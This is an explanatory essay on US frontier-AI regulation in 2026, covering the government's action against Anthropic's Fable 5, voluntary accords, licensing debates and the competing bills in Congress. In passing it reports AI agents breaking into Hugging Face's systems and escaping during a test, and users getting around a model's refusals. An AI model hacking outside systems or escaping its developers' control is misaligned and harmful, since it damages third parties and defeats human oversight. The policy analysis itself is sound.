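The Cato Institute generally opposes new regulation, including an FDA for AI. But in Cato's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's treatment of Fable was worse than an FDA for AI would be. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and let companies challenge them, and the law that created it limits its powers. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and had to negotiate in private. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" because companies will expect retaliation if they decline the voluntary tests.

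Anthropic's case was arguably less predictable than that. It received the letter even though it had let the government test Fable before the launch.

Londoño is a little too generous when he claims that the FDA's process guarantees fair treatment, since elsewhere in the article he accuses the agency of ordering extra reviews for political reasons. A statute makes arbitrary decisions easier to challenge, but it doesn't stop officials from making them.

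Officials' remarks give some support to his worry about favouritism. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He was describing the company's cooperation, whereas a drug regulator would be expected to say whether the product was safe.

Londoño concludes that Congress should set up a regime by statute, limited to significant risks and with firm checks on the officials who run it. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Notably for the question of whether AI should have its own regulator, an opponent of AI licensing ended up asking for a law because the government turned out to have a veto already.

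A new regulator wouldn't automatically remove that veto. Unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's powers, a company could satisfy the regulator and still receive another letter.

### The administration's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that this type of letter didn't need review by other departments, as licence applications do. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal". He didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

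The best arguments for working this way are speed, flexibility and secrecy. Making a rule with public comment can take a year or more, while attackers can use a new bypass the day they learn of it. A rule written in January may not fit the models released in June. An agency that published its exact concerns would also be giving attackers instructions. The CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which the government isn't expected to debate in public.

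These are good reasons for an emergency power, but regulators with proper statutes have such powers too. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order in 2019. Secrecy can justify hiding a bypass from the public, but not from the company that has to fix it, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Courts and congressional committees can examine classified material. As for nuclear weapons, Congress put nuclear technology under a detailed statute in 1946.

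The strongest argument is flexibility, because there are no agreed safety tests. But a statute could set a broad standard and still require written reasons and a deadline for review.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer the companies' agents did break into outside systems, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The White House responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amazon, whose researchers had found the Fable bypass, did not sign.

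The companies also agreed to work to stop their AI from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", and the accord's text leaves room for future laws.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he had told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on AI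 risks from the president's science advisers. According to the White House, it didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and it is building a system to receive their reports. This could fill part of the gap in California's reporting law, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack. But the official in charge is Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary who had publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives. Companies that report to him have none of the protection that pilots get when they report to NASA.

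On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company will form a team to monitor its models' safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

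The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. They will also choose and pay the auditors and write the standards themselves, and the audits have no deadline. Still, if they keep to these dates, they will have auditors in place well before 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual audits.

### What is binding

Most of these arrangements create no legal duty for an AI developer:

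| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Give the government early access to some models | Binds federal agencies, not developers |
| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | Get a licence before foreigners use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Ended on 30 June, but the department can reimpose it |
| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June | Fix security risks, cooperate on releases, report malicious activity | No set penalty, but a breach could bring back the controls |
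| Accord, 29 September | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Task force's warning, October | Report incidents promptly | None |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Hire an auditor and set internal standards | None |

Only export law has real force here. It supplied an enforcing body and, as Spencer Fane notes, criminal penalties, but no safety duty that a developer could read in advance and obey. The state laws set out clear duties but give nobody the power to stop a dangerous release.

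The voluntary promises may gain some force indirectly. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out could face a deception claim like California's against OpenAI. Trump could also use export controls against a company that breaks the accord. If he did, the accord would bind companies more tightly than its text suggests, but only while he cared about it.

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

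Trump's reason for postponing the May order is also one of the most common arguments against any American regulatory regime. Opponents argue that safety rules would slow American companies down while Chinese companies kept working. China would then build the most powerful systems first and gain the economic and military advantages. The resulting AI would be no safer, and an authoritarian government would control it.

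The strength of this argument depends partly on how far ahead America is in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Such estimates rely on benchmarks and released models, so they may miss what companies keep private.

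A seven-month lead is short enough for delays to matter, but the kind of delay makes a great difference. Suppose a regulator takes 30 days to review each new model, and the developer carries on with its research in the meantime. Every release then comes a month late, so the lead in released models falls from seven months to six and stays there. Now suppose the rules slow the research itself by a fraction *s*, while China continues at its old pace. After *t* months the lead is

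7 − *s* · *t*.

If *s* is 10 per cent, the lead disappears after 70 months, or nearly six years, and if it is 25 per cent, after only 28 months. The China argument is therefore a serious objection to rules that delay research, such as long waits for permission to train a model, but a weak one to incident reports or audits, which take some staff time and need not delay anything.

The calculation also assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models through distillation. If they do, delaying a public release also delays their copying. Rules that made developers guard their models against theft would protect America's lead directly.

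China is regulating AI too. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security, mainly to control what the chatbots say. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control.

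These are plans, and China has delayed a general AI law before. Its government could also enforce safety rules loosely against companies it wants to win. But the plans make it harder to assume that American rules would slow only the American side.

The Fable episode also complicates the argument about protecting America's lead. Three weeks after Trump postponed a voluntary order to protect that lead, his administration shut off a leading American model while China's Kimi K2.7 stayed available. Kahn reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the shutdown order would send Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt American AI companies. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. A published rule might have slowed American companies, but their customers would have known when a model could be withdrawn.

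## Proposals for a federal AI regulator, from 2023 to the bills of 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he favoured a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain scale and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

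IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency that lacked money and scientists could not keep up with companies. That September, he and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license advanced models, but Congress did not pass their proposal.

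In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. CSIS describes a wider shift in which the federal government grew more worried about overregulation and actively opposed state laws on frontier models. But by late 2026 several members of Congress had drafted bills quite close to what Altman had asked for in 2023.

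### The case for regulating frontier models

Two months after Altman's testimony, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a detailed argument for such a regime. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They thought frontier models posed three problems that ordinary regulation could not handle.

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can predict roughly how much a larger model will improve overall, but not which tasks it will learn to do. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step greatly improved its answers to maths problems without retraining. Tests done before release can therefore become out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

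Models are also hard to make safe once people are using them. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, as a trusted partner did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Finally, models spread. A thief can copy one, a competitor can build something similar, and anyone can download one that its developer has published. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked it online, after which no regulator could have recalled it.

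Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks. Experts would develop safety standards, developers would register and report to the government so that officials could anticipate developments, and a body would make sure companies met the standards. The first standards would require a developer to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders test it, base the release decision on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. For enforcement, they considered both licences and fines imposed by a supervisory authority. They acknowledged that either could slow innovation or come under the industry's control.

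President Biden adopted part of the second block in October 2023, when he ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

### Could licensing be enforced, and whom would it favour?

In the best-known reply to Altman, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. The government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but training keeps getting cheaper, so the surveillance would have to expand every year.

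They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the quoted rates of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though buying in bulk costs less. They also noted that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

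How long would a licensing rule last at that pace? If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, a model that costs *C*<sub>0</sub> today will cost *C*<sub>1</sub> after

*t* = ln(*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*<sub>1</sub>) / ln *r* years.

If costs fall 44-fold over seven years, they fall by a factor (*r*) of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. If costs fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

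They also objected that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. If only a handful were allowed to build the best models, thousands of products would depend on the same few systems and share their security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one model could be rejected everywhere. The licensed companies would also gain influence over policy, since they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

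Critics answered that these two claims conflict, because a rule nobody can enforce can't keep competitors out. The claims can be partly reconciled, since a startup in Boston would wait for a licence while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory would not. But most safety law also fails to stop people who ignore it, and few people think airlines should be allowed to fly without certificates because smugglers do.

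Containing an ability for a few years may also be worthwhile. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could patch software before attackers had the same tool. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a licence can't contain an ability forever, but it could still determine who gets it first and how well prepared everyone else is. That is a smaller benefit than Altman seemed to promise. The objection about incumbents has held up better, and it has influenced the bills of 2026, which put most of their duties on very large companies.

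Both men have since developed their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. They accept that AI is transformative, expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit the speed of its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience to AI risks as the most neglected defence. A country could patch its software faster and also license models, so resilience doesn't rule out a regulator, but the regulator shouldn't be the public's only protection against dangerous models.

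### Four tools that might not work as advertised

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and others, covers the more practical questions of whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically possible and whether any American institution could run them.

They found two common faults. First, the tool often doesn't match the harm. Registering AI systems, for instance, does little about a harm that is already illegal if nobody enforces the law. Second, different goals conflict once a rule becomes specific. A company can't easily check whether its software discriminates by race without collecting data on race, which privacy rules discourage. All four tools also need staff who understand AI, and the government has few. Licensing needs the most of these staff, because officials must agree on what a safe system looks like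 before they can approve one.

Any agency regulating AI would face these problems, so the paper advised legislators not to assume that a single AI super-regulator was the answer. It was more favourable to the reporting of harmful incidents and to outside audits that the government oversees.

This is a strong argument against a regulator for everything called AI. It is weaker against one that covers only catastrophic risks from a few companies, because such a body would have fewer goals to reconcile, though it would still have to hire experts.

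In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules should apply to large developers as organisations, selected by something like their annual spending on AI research. A compute threshold measures only one training run. It does not account for what a company does with a model before release, how it guards the weights, or the extra computing that newer models use when they answer. Bank regulators already oversee organisations in this way, supervising the bank as well as individual loans.

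Spending is also easier to measure than danger, and most startups would never come near the limit. The weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule is that it would not cover a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, although a compute threshold might well fail to cover it too.

### Amodei on why the time has come

In June 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, another leading developer, asked for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained why the company had not done so sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act against its developers, but not what form those risks would take or how to test for them. He argued that a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, citing the Collingridge dilemma and the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack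 the information they need. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later.

Mythos Preview changed his view. Its hacking skills showed, he argued, that the risks had arrived, with biological ones perhaps close behind. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration:

- Qualified third parties must test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
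- The government may block or reverse a release if the tests reveal an unacceptable risk of one of those kinds.
- Developers must protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, and thinks stricter rules may be needed if models become more like nuclear material than aircraft.

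Amodei's account of the timing is only partly convincing. It was unclear in 2023 exactly what form the risks would take, and a law passed that year might well have targeted the wrong ones. But Altman had told the Senate that May that models should be tested for whether they could escape, and three years later OpenAI's agents did escape. Amodei was also less opposed to early rules than the essay suggests. In August 2024 he wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047, as amended, probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. And a regulator created in 2024 could have spent two years hiring. Amodei now worries that even the policies under discussion are at least a year behind the technology.

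Elsewhere in the essay he complains that drug regulators are too slow and assume too readily that new products will fail. He expects AI to send them a great many good medicines. An AI regulator might develop the same habits. His answer is to limit it to four risks, but the FDA's mandate also began narrowly.

Both chief executives are open to the charge of self-interest. Testing costs a company like Anthropic little compared with its other spending, but could be expensive for a smaller competitor. Customers would also take official approval of a model as a sign that it is safe. Amodei could still be right, since a rule can help both Anthropic and the public. The provisions the company asks legislators to write are better evidence of its motives.

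### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

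The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

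Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out the main criticisms of the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any standard to meet. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The department could never write safety standards, and state laws on frontier models would lose their force.

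The self-certification is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, published only four months earlier, which proposed that the government authorise and inspect private testers. The court hearing is more consistent with the essay. Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market with almost no warning. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

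Even this critic found some improvements on rival bills, including the provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### How the bills in Congress developed

The main House proposal began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

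In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the proposal the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. He wanted Congress to fix it, though a simple count of supporters and opponents would group him with people who want no regulator at all.

In July the two sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested, although it keeps a compute threshold as well. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

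| Tier in the July bill | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
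| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

The bill measures these sums over the previous 36 months. The upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had raised $20 billion but sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, however capable its models were. The regulator could raise the thresholds, but the summary describes no power to lower them.

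Trahan later revised the bill, and two rival proposals followed. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a fuller discussion draft came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that the law should require them everywhere. He also admitted that Congress had failed to regulate social media (Schiff, 2026).

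*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table adds Anthropic's draft and details from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, through its AI testing centre | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
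| Who tests | Private verifiers with a government licence | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Private evaluators who register but certify themselves |
| What a model must satisfy | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Safety standards set by the government | The regulator, which must approve each release | No government standard |
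| Power to block | Temporary emergency orders | Commerce Secretary can block a release; separate emergency orders | No release without approval | Only by court order |
| State frontier laws | July version overrode them; revised version leaves stronger ones in place | Stronger state laws stay | Stronger state laws stay | Overrides them |

All four proposals would give the job to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and business, a double role similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. None would create an independent body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

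### Who should do the testing?

Private testers can start sooner, since the government doesn't have to hire them. The danger is that the companies they examine also pay them. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this with licences, a ban on misleading reports and a yearly review by Congress's auditors of whether the verifiers are independent. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, though its client can still hire a different verifier the next year.

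Government evaluators avoid that conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal policy, says that because there are only roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. It also warns that checks before release are effective only if the testing agency can keep up with every new model. Blumenthal raised the same worry in 2023. An understaffed agency would have to either delay releases or approve them without adequate review, and the 737 MAX crashes showed that inadequate review can be deadly.

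The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. Schiff's bill requires approval before release, which on its own would not have stopped OpenAI's test from going wrong in July. That same month, on the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

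### When could the government stop a model?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion that Anthropic later used. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to end it. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

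Anthropic had none of these rights when it lost Fable 5. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly remove the veto that the Commerce Department found in export law. However, the Fable letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the model, and a department that wanted to keep its old power could argue that this is a different reason from catastrophic risk.

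A high threshold protects companies from officials who overreact, but it also excludes most warning signs. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests under either the July bill or Anthropic's draft unless they could show that a catastrophe was about to follow. They would at least have heard about the incident, because the July summary lists loss of control among the events that developers must report, apparently even if no one is hurt.

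The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by requiring developers to get permission first, so official inaction would block a model. It is the bill closest to Altman's 2023 proposal, and the arguments about FDA approval apply to it most directly, including the First Amendment problem of licensing in advance.

### What counts as safe enough

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version did give verifiers a benchmark, which was whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

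The July benchmark sounds like Shavell's cost-benefit test but is much weaker. In the examples used earlier, a new model was worth $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, and a $30 million precaution could halve the chance of an accident with an expected cost of $100 million. Society gains $20 million if the developer takes the precaution. Under the July benchmark the developer could skip it, because the model's annual value far exceeds the expected cost of an accident with or without it. A valuable enough model would pass with almost any level of care. A better test would be whether any further precaution would cost less than the harm it prevents.

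The SAFE AI Act lets the government set the standards and allows them to cover more than any earlier bill did. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the computing power and other resources that go into them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

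Supporters of such a power fear that automated research could outpace any tests. But the argument about China counts most strongly against this kind of rule, because the rule would slow research itself instead of delaying a release by a few weeks. To limit the damage from a bad decision, the outline includes what its sponsors call strong oversight and due process. It is unclear whether officials could tell a safe rate of progress from a dangerous one, and nobody has proposed a way to measure the difference.

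### Liability, state laws and starting dates

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a clear claim under it. In Shavell's terms, this raises the chance of a successful suit. It doesn't help when the harm exceeds what the developer owns, so the bill needs its other parts. A House Democrat proposed separate legislation in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

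The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on penalties and left general laws alone. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, whereas state laws set their limits per violation. Under the federal bill, a company that ignored a duty for two months could owe $60 million, so skipping a $30 million precaution could cost more than taking it.

Between June and December, the federal proposals came to leave more room for state laws. The June draft would have overridden them for three years, and the July bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Foundation for American Innovation, which thought the July bill unusually promising, noted that it mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. By December, none of the three bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer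 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to follow federal rules as well as California's.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the standards would begin at the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act gave its regulator 180 days to write its three main sets of rules, which looks optimistic given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record and Europe's late standards. The SAFE AI Act's delay is partly a result of its ambition, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. A sensible compromise would be to start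 the emergency power and incident reporting first, and the standards when they are ready.

In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal instead proposed a bill that would have the government test advanced models before designing a permanent regulator. The text on congress.wiki gives the responsible Secretary 360 days to recommend a form of federal oversight based on the test results. The Secretary would also propose options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely.

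### Could any of them pass?

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

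Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of the session to push through a bill of their choosing. One candidate was a proposal by John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a deal on it was a long way off.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Republican votes. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

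Republican support is thin so far. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who stresses that it leaves Utah free to set its own safeguards. A deal may well depend on restoring some limit on state laws, which would lose some of the bills' current supporters.

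An emergency power to stop a dangerous model seems the most likely part of these proposals to survive. All of them include some form of it, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for AI, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. The administration has already used such a power without a statute. But Trump has preferred voluntary agreements to binding duties, and the government's Super Intelligence Force has until mid-February to decide on its own approach.
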